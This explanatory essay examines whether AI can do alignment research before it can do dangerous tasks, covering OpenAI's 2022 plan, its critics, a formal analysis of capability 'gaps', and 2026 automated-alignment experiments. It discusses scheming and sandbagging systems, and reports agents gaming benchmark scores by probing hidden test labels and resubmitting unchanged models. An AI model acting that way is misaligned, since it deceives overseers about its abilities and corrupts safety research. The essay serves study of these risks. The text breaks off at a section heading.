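# Is alignment research easier than every dangerous task? OpenAI's hope and the arguments about it

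## OpenAI's 2022 plan and the doubt about it

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Capability is what a system can do, whatever it is pursuing. For example, a chess program that sees twenty moves ahead but loses on purpose, because its training rewarded short games, is capable but misaligned, and making it a stronger player would not help. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), loosely describes alignment as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines misalignment broadly enough to include both a chatbot that ignores an instruction and a powerful system that undermines human control.

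Alignment and capability can be hard to tell apart in a language model (a system that learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it). In a comment on Søren Elverlin's *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T.* (2023), Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, wrote that teaching a model to understand instructions better improves its capability, whereas training it to follow instructions it already understands is alignment. He granted that some people would call both alignment.

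Since 2022 OpenAI has wanted AI systems to do much of the research on alignment. It hopes that a system can become useful for this research before it becomes able to do serious harm. Developers could then use a fairly safe system to work out how to make the dangerous ones safe. Critics doubt that the abilities arrive in that order. One of them, Elverlin, put the hope most sharply, as the claim that alignment research is "strictly easier than any dangerous task".

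Jan Leike, of OpenAI's alignment team, explained why a laboratory would want such a thing in a post of March 2022 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. A complete solution to alignment might lie outside the set of problems that humans can solve, he argued, so the sensible target was something smaller. He called it a minimal viable product for alignment, or alignment MVP, after the start-up term for the most basic version of a product that is already worth using. An alignment MVP is an AI system aligned and capable enough to advance alignment research better than humans can, so that people can use it to align its more capable successors. (Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who took up the term later, puts the required level at that of top human experts.)

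Leike did not think the system had to be smarter than the best alignment researchers, since machines can work faster than people and try many things at once. He also did not think it had to be perfectly aligned, because a model that withheld some information could still help if it sometimes produced something useful. He had a practical reason for automating the research as well. The field had more ideas than people to pursue them, and automation would let a laboratory get more alignment research done by spending money on computing power.

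He also saw a danger that a system very close in design to an alignment MVP might speed up AI in general more than it sped up alignment, because experimental alignment research is much like other machine-learning research day to day. Leike answered that machine-learning research would probably be automated anyway, in which case building an alignment MVP would not change the overall pace.

### The post of August 2022

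On 24 August 2022, Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu publicly presented the idea as OpenAI's approach in *Our approach to alignment research*. Their long-term concern was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly any intellectual task. They thought that even without fundamentally new ideas about alignment, OpenAI could probably build systems aligned enough to advance alignment research substantially. The approach had three "pillars", each depending on the one before it.

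OpenAI's plan started from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI had used the method to make InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. People preferred InstructGPT to a model a hundred times larger that had only had the initial training on text. The extra training used less than 2% of the computing power that went into GPT-3's initial training, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. But InstructGPT still failed at some simple instructions, sometimes made things up and did not reliably refuse harmful requests. The more serious long-term problem was that the method assumes people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Leike, Schulman and Wu expected that to stop being true as models took on work such as finding every flaw in a large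 body of code, and they worried that models might learn to tell evaluators what they wanted to hear.

The next pillar was therefore to train models that help people evaluate other models. A person would normally have to read a book to judge a summary of it, but checking is much quicker if a model also writes chapter summaries. OpenAI also trained a model to write critical comments on its own summaries, and people who saw the comments found 50% more flaws on average. The comments helped even with summaries that people had written to look plausible but be wrong.

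The third pillar was to train AI systems to do alignment research. Leike, Schulman and Wu wrote that nobody knew of a solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became, and that finding one was likely to be very difficult. They aimed instead to build and align a system that could make "faster and better alignment research progress than humans can". As such systems took over more of the work, human researchers would spend less time producing alignment research and more time reviewing what the systems produced. The three believed that reviewing research was much easier than producing it. Eventually people would hand over almost all of the intellectual labour. The three said that none of OpenAI's models was good enough for this in 2022, and that they did not know when one would be.

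The plan looks feasible because, according to Leike, Schulman and Wu, OpenAI would need only "narrower" AI systems with "human-level capabilities in the relevant domains" to match human alignment researchers. They expected such systems to be easier to align than general-purpose systems or systems much smarter than people. Their supporting reasons were brief and mostly about the language models of the time, which did not act on their own and could do a lot of the work without unrestricted access to the internet.

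OpenAI took some of this back at the end of its list of limitations, writing that it might be no easier to align a model that can meaningfully speed up alignment research than to align AGI. It restated the worry by saying that the least capable models that are any help "might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned". If so, OpenAI would not get much help from its own systems.

They offered the two sentences as equivalent, but one is about how hard the helper is to align and the other is about how much damage it could do if the alignment failed. A system might be easy to align but very dangerous if misaligned, or hard to align but harmless. They did not say how likely they thought either case was, or how OpenAI would find out which one it was in, and much of the later criticism started from those omissions.

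### The critics, and where "strictly easier" came from

Around 1 December 2022, Rob Bensinger's *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* relayed a message from his colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with OpenAI's approach, which Bensinger summed up as a variant of using relatively unaligned AI to align AI. But they thought it very important that OpenAI had a plan and had published it, because a written plan forces an organisation to state its crucial assumptions in one place. They challenged two rival laboratories, Anthropic and DeepMind, to publish their plans. They also asked readers to write down their assessments of OpenAI's plan before Yudkowsky and Soares published any of their own thoughts,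 to see whether the field could find the problems without them.

Leike joined the discussion, thanked people for the critiques and pointed them to a longer defence of the approach he had posted on his blog on 5 December. He did not expect it to persuade most people there.

One commenter on Bensinger's post addressed the last limitation. OpenAI had acknowledged the problem, the commenter wrote, but had not said exactly what it was assuming or how it would notice that the assumption was false. The commenter asked whether the company would keep building more capable models, each time hoping that the new one would be powerful enough to help. The commenter also saw only a few ways for the plan to favour alignment over AI progress in general: the assistants might be useful only for alignment research, OpenAI might manage to restrict general assistants to that use, or there might be enough time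 for alignment even with general assistants in general use. The commenter believed none of these. The objection about AI progress is close to the one Leike had raised against himself in March.

On 18 January 2023, Elverlin posted a critique that he had presented to an AI safety reading group. He assessed OpenAI's approach against a management checklist that says goals should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. Under "achievable", he read the plan as proposing an AI narrow enough to be harmless but still able to contribute to alignment research. He found this implausible because people had called much easier problems "AGI-complete" (solvable only by a general intelligence) and because research is widely thought to require general reasoning. Under risk analysis, he complained that OpenAI had acknowledged that the least capable useful system might already be dangerous,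 but had only listed this as a limitation and not pursued it. He also imagined OpenAI's alignment team discovering that any productive system it could build would be potentially dangerous, and doubted that the chief executive would stop work on capabilities if the team asked. He described that part of the post as closer to intuition than to impartial analysis.

Afterwards, in the comments, a reader asked Elverlin which easier problems he had in mind, and he suggested a few, including full self-driving. The reader replied that writing *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, might well take less general intelligence than driving from New York to San Francisco. Elverlin then clarified, in the wording that became famous, that he doubted OpenAI's hope that alignment research would turn out to be "strictly easier than any dangerous task".

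The claim that alignment research is easier than every dangerous task is Elverlin's, and OpenAI never asserted anything so strong. Leike, Schulman and Wu said that a useful system could be narrower than a general one and that they expected it to be easier to align. They did not say that it would be unable to do anything dangerous, and the last limitation they list allows that it might be dangerous from the start. Elverlin was compressing their position in a comment thread in order to doubt it. His version is still useful because it is definite enough that a single dangerous task easier than alignment research would refute it. The hope OpenAI expressed might survive such a counterexample.

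### What became of the aim

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to pursue this aim. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, said they would lead the team and try to solve, within four years, the alignment of AI systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that date. The immediate goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it in very large numbers to align more capable systems step by step. To check that this researcher was aligned, the team planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and for problems inside the model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

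The announcement does not use the word "narrower". In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) objected that a human-level alignment researcher would be an AGI and would be just as good at making AI more capable. He also doubted that OpenAI could build a system strong enough to be useful but not too strong to align.

The superalignment team lasted ten months. On 17 May 2024 Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that OpenAI no longer had a separate team and was folding the work into its other research groups. Sutskever had announced his departure a few days earlier. Leike also resigned, writing that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Four days after the Axios report, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never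 fulfilled its promise to give the team 20% of its computing power. By late August Leike, Schulman and Wu, who wrote the 2022 post, had all left the company (Fortune, 2024). Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

OpenAI still kept the idea. In its later statement of principles, the company wrote that it believed greater intelligence could help align superintelligence, but that this was "not yet proven". *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Grant Harvey, 2025) describes a livestream on 28 October 2025 in which Altman, the chief executive, announced the goals of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a true AI researcher by 2028. According to The Decoder, Pachocki's roadmap set the second goal for March 2028 and described a fully autonomous system that runs its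 own research projects.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared that it had met its intern goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher would choose its own research questions and work with less human supervision, according to Fortune (2026). Alignment is now one use of a more general system than the narrow helper of 2022. OpenAI wrote, "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." Its stated goal is now a system that speeds up the rest of AI along with alignment, which Leike had described as a danger in his first post on the subject.

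OpenAI acknowledged the risk in the same September post, writing that it could not assume that progress in alignment would keep pace with capability. Pachocki wrote the same day that OpenAI's first priority included building an automated researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem". He also wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

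In November 2026 Altman and his OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman rejected the idea of gradually handing control to AI, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. In its progress report that month, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI warned against reading the report as a sign that the company intends to pursue fully self-improving AI. It also reported that people remained central to its research. The human working time it could document on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, as the company hired researchers and others moved over from different work.

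## What "strictly easier than every dangerous task" means

Elverlin used the phrase "strictly easier" in a comment without defining it there. One precise definition is that task A is strictly easier than task B if every buildable AI system that can do B can also do A, and at least one buildable system can do A but not B. Among schoolchildren, for example, addition is strictly easier than long division if every child who can do long division can add, and some child who can add cannot do long division.

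Let R stand for alignment research. The claim that Elverlin doubted is then that S(D) is a proper subset of S(R) for every dangerous task D. (R is really a bundle of jobs, some much harder than others, but treating it as one task does no harm yet.)

OpenAI's plan depends on a gap, meaning that the company can build at least one system that belongs to S(R) and lies outside S(D) for every dangerous D. In 2022, OpenAI conceded that the least capable helpful models might already be too dangerous if misaligned, which in effect meant that there might be no gap. The
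claim and the gap are equivalent under one assumption, but not in general.

### If ability is a single quantity

Suppose that a single number measures how able a system is, and that a system can do a task if its number reaches the task's threshold. The threshold is 60 for alignment research and 70, 80 and 95 for three dangerous tasks, so any system that can do one of the dangerous tasks can also do the research. If somebody can build a system at 65, in the gap between research and the easiest dangerous task, that system can do the research but none of the dangerous tasks. Research is then strictly easier than each of the three, and the claim is true.

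The argument works in reverse too. If a system at 65 can do the research and nothing dangerous, then every dangerous threshold must be above 65, and any system that reaches one can also do the research. So on a single scale, with a finite list of dangerous tasks, the claim is true exactly when the gap exists.

The claim requires that laboratories can build the system at 65. Suppose each new generation of models is such a large step that laboratories go from 55 straight to 75. Research still has a lower threshold than the dangerous task at 70, but every system they build that can do the research can also do that task, so the claim is false.

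The list has to be finite because an endless one might have no lowest threshold. Dangerous tasks at 61, 60.5, 60.25 and so on would each be harder than research, yet any system even slightly above 60 could do some of them. No laboratory works from an endless list, so this is mostly a technicality. Even on a finite list, though, adding a task can remove a gap but never create one. The same is true of lowering the level of harm at which a task counts as dangerous.

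In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith calls a version of the gap a "sweet spot", a zone of capability development in which frontier systems could radically improve safety efforts but could not disempower humanity, given the countermeasures people have taken. He is not sure the world will get to benefit from such a zone, especially for long.

Carlsmith's sweet spot is easier to satisfy than a gap in one respect, because disempowering humanity is the only danger he counts. A system inside it might still be able to shut down a hospital's computers. Whether a system can do a dangerous task also depends partly on its surroundings, which the notation S(D) doesn't show. Better network security takes systems out of S(D) without changing them, so Carlsmith thinks countermeasures can widen the sweet spot. He also allows that different kinds of safety work may have different sweet spots. Helping people to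 coordinate, for instance, might take less capability than alignment research.

### If systems have different strengths

The equivalence no longer holds once systems can be good at different things. AI systems' abilities are uneven compared with people's, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements by a research organisation that tests AI agents. How uneven they are, and whether alignment research draws on the same abilities as dangerous tasks, are empirical questions. Imagining three systems with different capability profiles (lists of what each can do) is enough to show why the claim and the gap are not equivalent.

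| System | Alignment research | Danger 1: breaking into secure networks | Danger 2: designing a pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | yes | yes | no |
| y | yes | no | yes |
| z | yes | yes | yes |

Here S(R) is {x, y, z}, S(danger 1) is {x, z} and S(danger 2) is {y, z}. The last two sets are proper subsets of S(R), so alignment research is strictly easier than either danger and the claim is true. But there is no gap, because a laboratory that wants a research assistant must choose among one that can break into networks, one that can design a pathogen and one that can do both.

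This happens because the claim compares research with the dangerous tasks one at a time, and a different system can be the example each time. System y can do the research without being able to break into networks, and system x can do it without being able to design a pathogen. But the plan needs a single system that can do the research and none of the dangerous tasks, and neither x nor y meets that requirement.

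The claim can also become false while a system that can do alignment research and nothing dangerous still exists. For example, there might be two systems, g and h, that can both do alignment research. h can also break into networks, while g can do nothing dangerous, so the claim is true and g is the gap. Then somebody builds k, a hacking tool that can only break into networks. S(breaking into networks) grows from {h} to {h, k}, while S(R) is still {g, h}. Since k is not in S(R), research is no longer strictly easier than breaking into networks, and the claim is false. k may well make the world more dangerous, but g is unchanged, and the laboratory can use it just as it could before.

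So the claim can be true even if there is no gap, and a counterexample to the claim does not always rule one out. If some system, such as k, can do a dangerous task but not research, the claim is false, but there may still be a gap. If every system that can do research can also do a certain dangerous task, the claim is false and there is no gap.

Elverlin's appeal to "AGI-complete" problems, if correct, would give a counterexample of the more damaging kind. In the comments on *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T*, he explained AGI-completeness as the idea that a large class of tasks are equally difficult, by rough analogy with classes in computer science. Equally difficult tasks have the same set S, so if alignment research and even one dangerous task both belonged to that class, every system that could help with alignment research would also be dangerous.

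To show that there is no gap, though, a critic only has to show that every research system can do at least one dangerous task. The task can differ from system to system, as x, y and z illustrate. A defender of the plan has to produce one research system and show that it can do none of the dangerous tasks. That is also hard, because it requires showing that a system cannot do something.

### How often a system has to succeed

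To defend his view of driving and research, Elverlin wrote that he could imagine a very well-trained chimpanzee having a 0.1% chance of driving from New York to San Francisco, but could not imagine one producing anything comparable to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That chimpanzee counts as able to make the drive only if one success in a thousand is enough, so the sets S(t) are undefined until someone specifies the required success rate.

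METR does this with what it calls a time horizon. It first estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each of its tasks, most of which are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success from that time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance.

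A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the method, reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the same models' 50% horizons. A model that completes hour-long tasks half the time would thus complete only 10- to 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) started from the hypothesis that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Under that hypothesis, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord later gave up the hypothesis, but it shows how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

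Dangerous tasks and alignment research may require very different success rates. Suppose each of an attacker's attempts has a 10% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the attacker has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. A system that usually fails can still be dangerous if its failures have little consequence and one success is enough to do the harm.

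Suppose a safety conclusion rests on 20 research findings, each with a 5% chance of containing an undetected error. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 findings are sound is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one contains an error. To reduce that to 5%, the chance of an undetected error in each finding would have to fall to about 1 in 400.

Safety assessments combine findings in this way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme in which AI agents and people produce a body of research, then use it to estimate the probability that the next generation of agents is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). An error in one finding doesn't necessarily overturn the estimate, particularly if other findings support the same point, so 64% is not the chance that the conclusion is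 wrong. Bowkis and colleagues also stress that the errors are unlikely to be independent.

The 88% figure also depends heavily on the attempts being independent. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and gave mixed results on the rest. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed third, so that its average success rate is 50%. Twenty independent attempts at that rate would all fail about one time in a million. But twenty attempts at a single task drawn at random from METR's would all fail about a third of the time, because the agent always fails on about a third of the tasks.

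This pattern goes beyond GPT-5. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Some of the agreement could be an artefact of testing. Zhao warns that runs launched together may be correlated because they share infrastructure or because the model makes nearly the same choices each time. Either way, an attacker should not expect 20 tries at one network to be as good as 20 independent tries.

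An attacker who will accept any network is in a better position. If a system can always break into one network in ten and never into the others, repeated attempts on a given network leave the chance of success at 10%, but attempts on 20 networks picked at random bring it back to about 88%. If defenders shut the attacker out after five attempts, the chance is only 41%.

Researchers can also benefit from repeated attempts when they can easily recognise a good result. If one proposed experiment in ten is worth running and a person can tell which one, an assistant that usually proposes bad experiments is still useful. Research needs a very high success rate where errors go unnoticed. METR (2026) puts the requirement at 98% or more for some tasks where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify. Even at 98%, 20 independent findings would include at least one error about a third of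 the time. Nobody yet knows which systems meet such a standard over a wide range of work. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with well under 1% of them faulty.

Each set should therefore be defined with a success rate, and the rate can differ between research and dangerous tasks. Suppose a system succeeds 40% of the time both at breaking into a certain kind of network and at judging whether a new model is safe. With a 50% threshold for both tasks, it counts as capable of neither. But if the attack needs only a 10% success rate to be dangerous and the judgement needs 99% to be useful, the system is dangerous and no use for judging safety. Using 50% for both leaves some dangerous systems out of S(D) and includes some unreliable researchers in S(R), and both errors make a gap look more likely than it is.

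### Ability and what developers can elicit

A system may also fail a test that it has the ability to pass. Getting a system to show what it can do is called elicitation, and test scores can depend heavily on it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of unfamiliar games. The scores tripled after OpenAI changed the harness, the software that connects the model to the game, so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and could condense a long history. GPT-5.6 Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

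Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, showed a similar difference in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports that the model scored 62.7% with a standard harness that let it carry forward notes of its choosing, and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests. The second run also cost less ($19,000 against $26,000).

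Capability should be judged differently for dangerous tasks and for alignment research. A model belongs in S(D) if any realistic setup would let it do the dangerous task, because a thief could try harnesses that the developer never tried. For the research, the developer can count only on what it manages to elicit. A system might have the right abilities for a gap and still be no help, because nobody can get good alignment research out of it.

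In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith treats this as a separate way for the plan to fail. He expects that AI systems capable of causing a loss of human control would also be capable of alignment research at the level of top human experts. (This is half of the claim Elverlin doubted, applied to one dangerous task.) So he worries more about systems that could do the research but do not do it safely for their developers. A scheming system might sabotage the work or deliberately perform below its ability ("sandbag").

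A system with no hidden aims could also do alignment research poorly. Alignment is a young field, with few examples and few experts to help train a system, and Carlsmith adds that developers may not do enough of the tedious engineering a particular task requires. They may also be unable to tell good research from bad, in which case training could teach a system to appeal to its evaluators' biases or cheat on their tests.

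Sandbagging could also distort tests of dangerous ability. If a scheming system held back on them, its developers could conclude that they had found a gap when they had not. METR tries to reduce unintentional underperformance. Before its main tests, it runs a new model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses a suitable harness and fixes failures unrelated to ability. But failure never proves that a system can't do a task in the way that success proves it can, because somebody else might get the system to succeed.

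### Needing less ability and arriving earlier

The definition of a gap doesn't involve dates. A harmless research assistant might be possible to build this year but remain unbuilt because a more general system sells better. A laboratory that trains its models mostly on hacking exercises might get a dangerous hacker first, even if the same computing power could have produced the assistant. The tool k could also appear years before any system able to do alignment research, and that wouldn't show whether g is possible.

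Even if ability lies on a single scale, so that AI can do the easier task first, the time between the two depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose, for illustration, that the easiest dangerous task required twice the time horizon that useful research did. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR found that the 50% horizon doubled about every 207 days, which would give developers nearly seven months with a system that could do the research but not the dangerous task. In January 2026, METR wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since that paper. At that pace they double in roughly three and a half months, so developers would have about half as long.

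So someone can consistently think that alignment research needs less ability and that this will be of little use. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) takes roughly this position. It grants that AI research is a narrower task than AGI, which is why people hope it will be easier to make safe, but it doesn't predict a discrete "AGI moment" or a clear gap in time after AI can do expert-level research.

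Elverlin offered to bet that there would be no period longer than three months in which AI could contribute as much to alignment as *Superintelligence* did but couldn't drive from New York to San Francisco. The bet depends on how fast AI improves as well as on which task takes more ability. Even if the drive takes more ability, he would win if AI could do it within three months of being able to make the alignment contribution.

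## What counts as alignment research, and how much of it AI systems can do

Alignment research includes several kinds of work, and an AI system may be good at one and useless at another. Work on weak-to-strong supervision alone can involve all of them. In this setup, researchers train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future system whose work people cannot fully check. The researchers know the right answers but keep them out of the training, then use them to measure how well the strong model does despite the weak model's mistakes.

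| Job | Example |
|---|---|
| Writing and running experiments | Train the strong model on the weak model's answers and measure how often it is right |
| Improving a given metric | Find a training method that makes it right more often |
| Choosing and carrying out an open-ended project | Find out why strong models sometimes ignore a weak teacher's mistakes, and write a paper that experts would accept |
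| Producing new concepts or research directions | Think of using a weak model in place of human supervisors to begin with |
| Judging whether a successor is safe | Decide whether results like these, with everything else known about the next system, justify deploying it |

The table lists the jobs in rough order of difficulty for current AI systems. The order is not strict, since a system might be a good judge of experiments it could not run itself, but it roughly matches how hard the results are to check, which is how Carlsmith sorts research. The easiest to check is work on a metric, which he calls "number-go-up". Next is normal science, where people check claims against experiments or proofs. The hardest is conceptual research, where people mostly have to rely on thinking about the claims.

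Whether there is a gap depends on which job people mean. More systems can run an experiment than can do all five jobs, so the first group is more likely to include a harmless one. There could be a gap for running experiments but not for judging a successor, so two people who disagree about the gap could both be right if they have different jobs in mind.

### What "help", "accelerate" and "solve" refer to

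OpenAI's 2022 concession was partly about the least capable models that can help with alignment research at all. A model that can run experiments is capable enough to help. Finding a bug in a researcher's training script also counts as help, even if it doesn't speed up the field.

The same concession mentioned models that can "meaningfully accelerate" the research, which is more demanding. Suppose that experiments take up 60% of researchers' time and AI makes them ten times faster. The other 40% takes as long as before, so a year's work now takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 years, and research goes a little over twice as fast. Even instant experiments would make it only two and a half times as fast. Similarly, OpenAI expects that the tasks in its own research that are hardest to automate will take up more of people's effort and become the bottleneck. How many of the five jobs a system must do to meaningfully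 accelerate the research therefore depends on how much time each job takes and how large a speed-up counts as meaningful.

An alignment MVP in Carlsmith's sense needs all five, because it performs "all the cognitive tasks involved in alignment research" as well as humans do. People might still supervise such a system. Carlsmith uses a separate term, "hand-off", for the point when people no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research.

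An AI system could do every alignment research job well and still not solve alignment. Carlsmith allows that research at the level of top human experts might not be enough, however much of it is done, or that time and money might run out first. People also mean different things by a solution. Leike, Schulman and Wu had in mind one that would keep working however capable AI became. Pachocki used a lower standard when he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring. He meant that none had done so with enough confidence to keep scaling responsibly at full speed.

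Elverlin's example, a contribution like *Superintelligence*, is among the harder kinds of alignment research because that book gave the field many of its concepts. An AI system could run useful experiments for years without making a contribution of that kind.

### Writing and running experiments

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could take over whole research projects. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that were submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question, which is close to alignment, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Anthropic's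 Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, additional computing credit and full web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. The only technical obstacle the agents could not overcome was a bug in the software they ran on, which the researchers patched. Nine of the eleven study collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

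OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. It also reported that researchers were posting less in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and that one team had stopped holding its help sessions because so few people came. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

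OpenAI's claim to have an automated research intern rests on these internal measurements. The claim is consistent with the interventions because the intern is supposed to work under human direction, and a researcher who steps in once may still save most of a day. But the figures do not show that the agent can work unsupervised. They also cover all of the company's research, so they do not show how much of the help went to alignment.

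### Improving a given metric

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an attempt by Wen, Qiu and colleagues to automate work on weak-to-strong supervision. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better training methods. Both models in the experiments were small. The weak one had about half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the strong one about four billion. The models' main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred.

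The agents tried to raise a score called the performance gap recovered, or PGR. Let w be the weak teacher's accuracy, c the strong model's accuracy when it trains on the right answers, and s its accuracy when it trains with the method under test. Then

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 65% has a PGR of 0.25. A PGR of 1 would mean that the strong model reached the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes.

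Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Wen and colleagues wrote that the agents outperform human researchers, but that claim is too broad, because the two people were adjusting existing methods while the agents could invent new ones and put in far more hours. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so part of the 0.97 may come from choosing methods that happened to suit the test data.

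Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding to check whether they suited only the test data. Anthropic's companion post, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected that their way of drawing out the model's own preferences was too crude. Anthropic's post calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a different one, which had scored 0.78 in the original experiment. The only attempt to transfer a method to production therefore failed, and it did not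 test the winning method.

The agents also gamed the score. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and told the strong model to pick that answer without using the teacher. Agents worked out some hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries, so people still decided which results counted.

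#### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this kind of work to ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving up the truth to agree with a user) and complying with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find ways of retraining a small model. The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test questions. Each method got about half an hour of training on a single processor and was not allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour. The evaluator rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

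A method's score on each benchmark was the percentage of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0 overall, although its ordinary average would be 40%. This stopped the agents from neglecting the harder benchmarks. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents did not know about. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.

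For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each and proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and improve their ideas before submitting them, while the agents could see a score, change the method and try again. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and since the scores are noisy, it is likely to be partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and improved the safety score, though some might have done so after a few rounds of debugging. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and better incentives, might have done better than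 their volunteers.

They read the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people would choose the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would then refine what the agents found. An agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the researchers.

Another experiment came close to what OpenAI proposed in 2022, since it used a current model to help align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After retraining on around 2,400 examples, this model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, which measures only those ten failures.

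Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs. Most of the cheats were resubmissions of an unchanged model, which could score higher by luck. The count may be too low, because Claude Opus 4.8 did both the research and the final check for cheating, and may have overlooked the same things in both roles.

In both studies, Anthropic's staff and fellows tested Anthropic's models, so all the evidence is self-reported. The code is public, and outsiders can repeat the work on the small open models but not the experiment on the early version of Opus 4.8.

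### Carrying out an open-ended project

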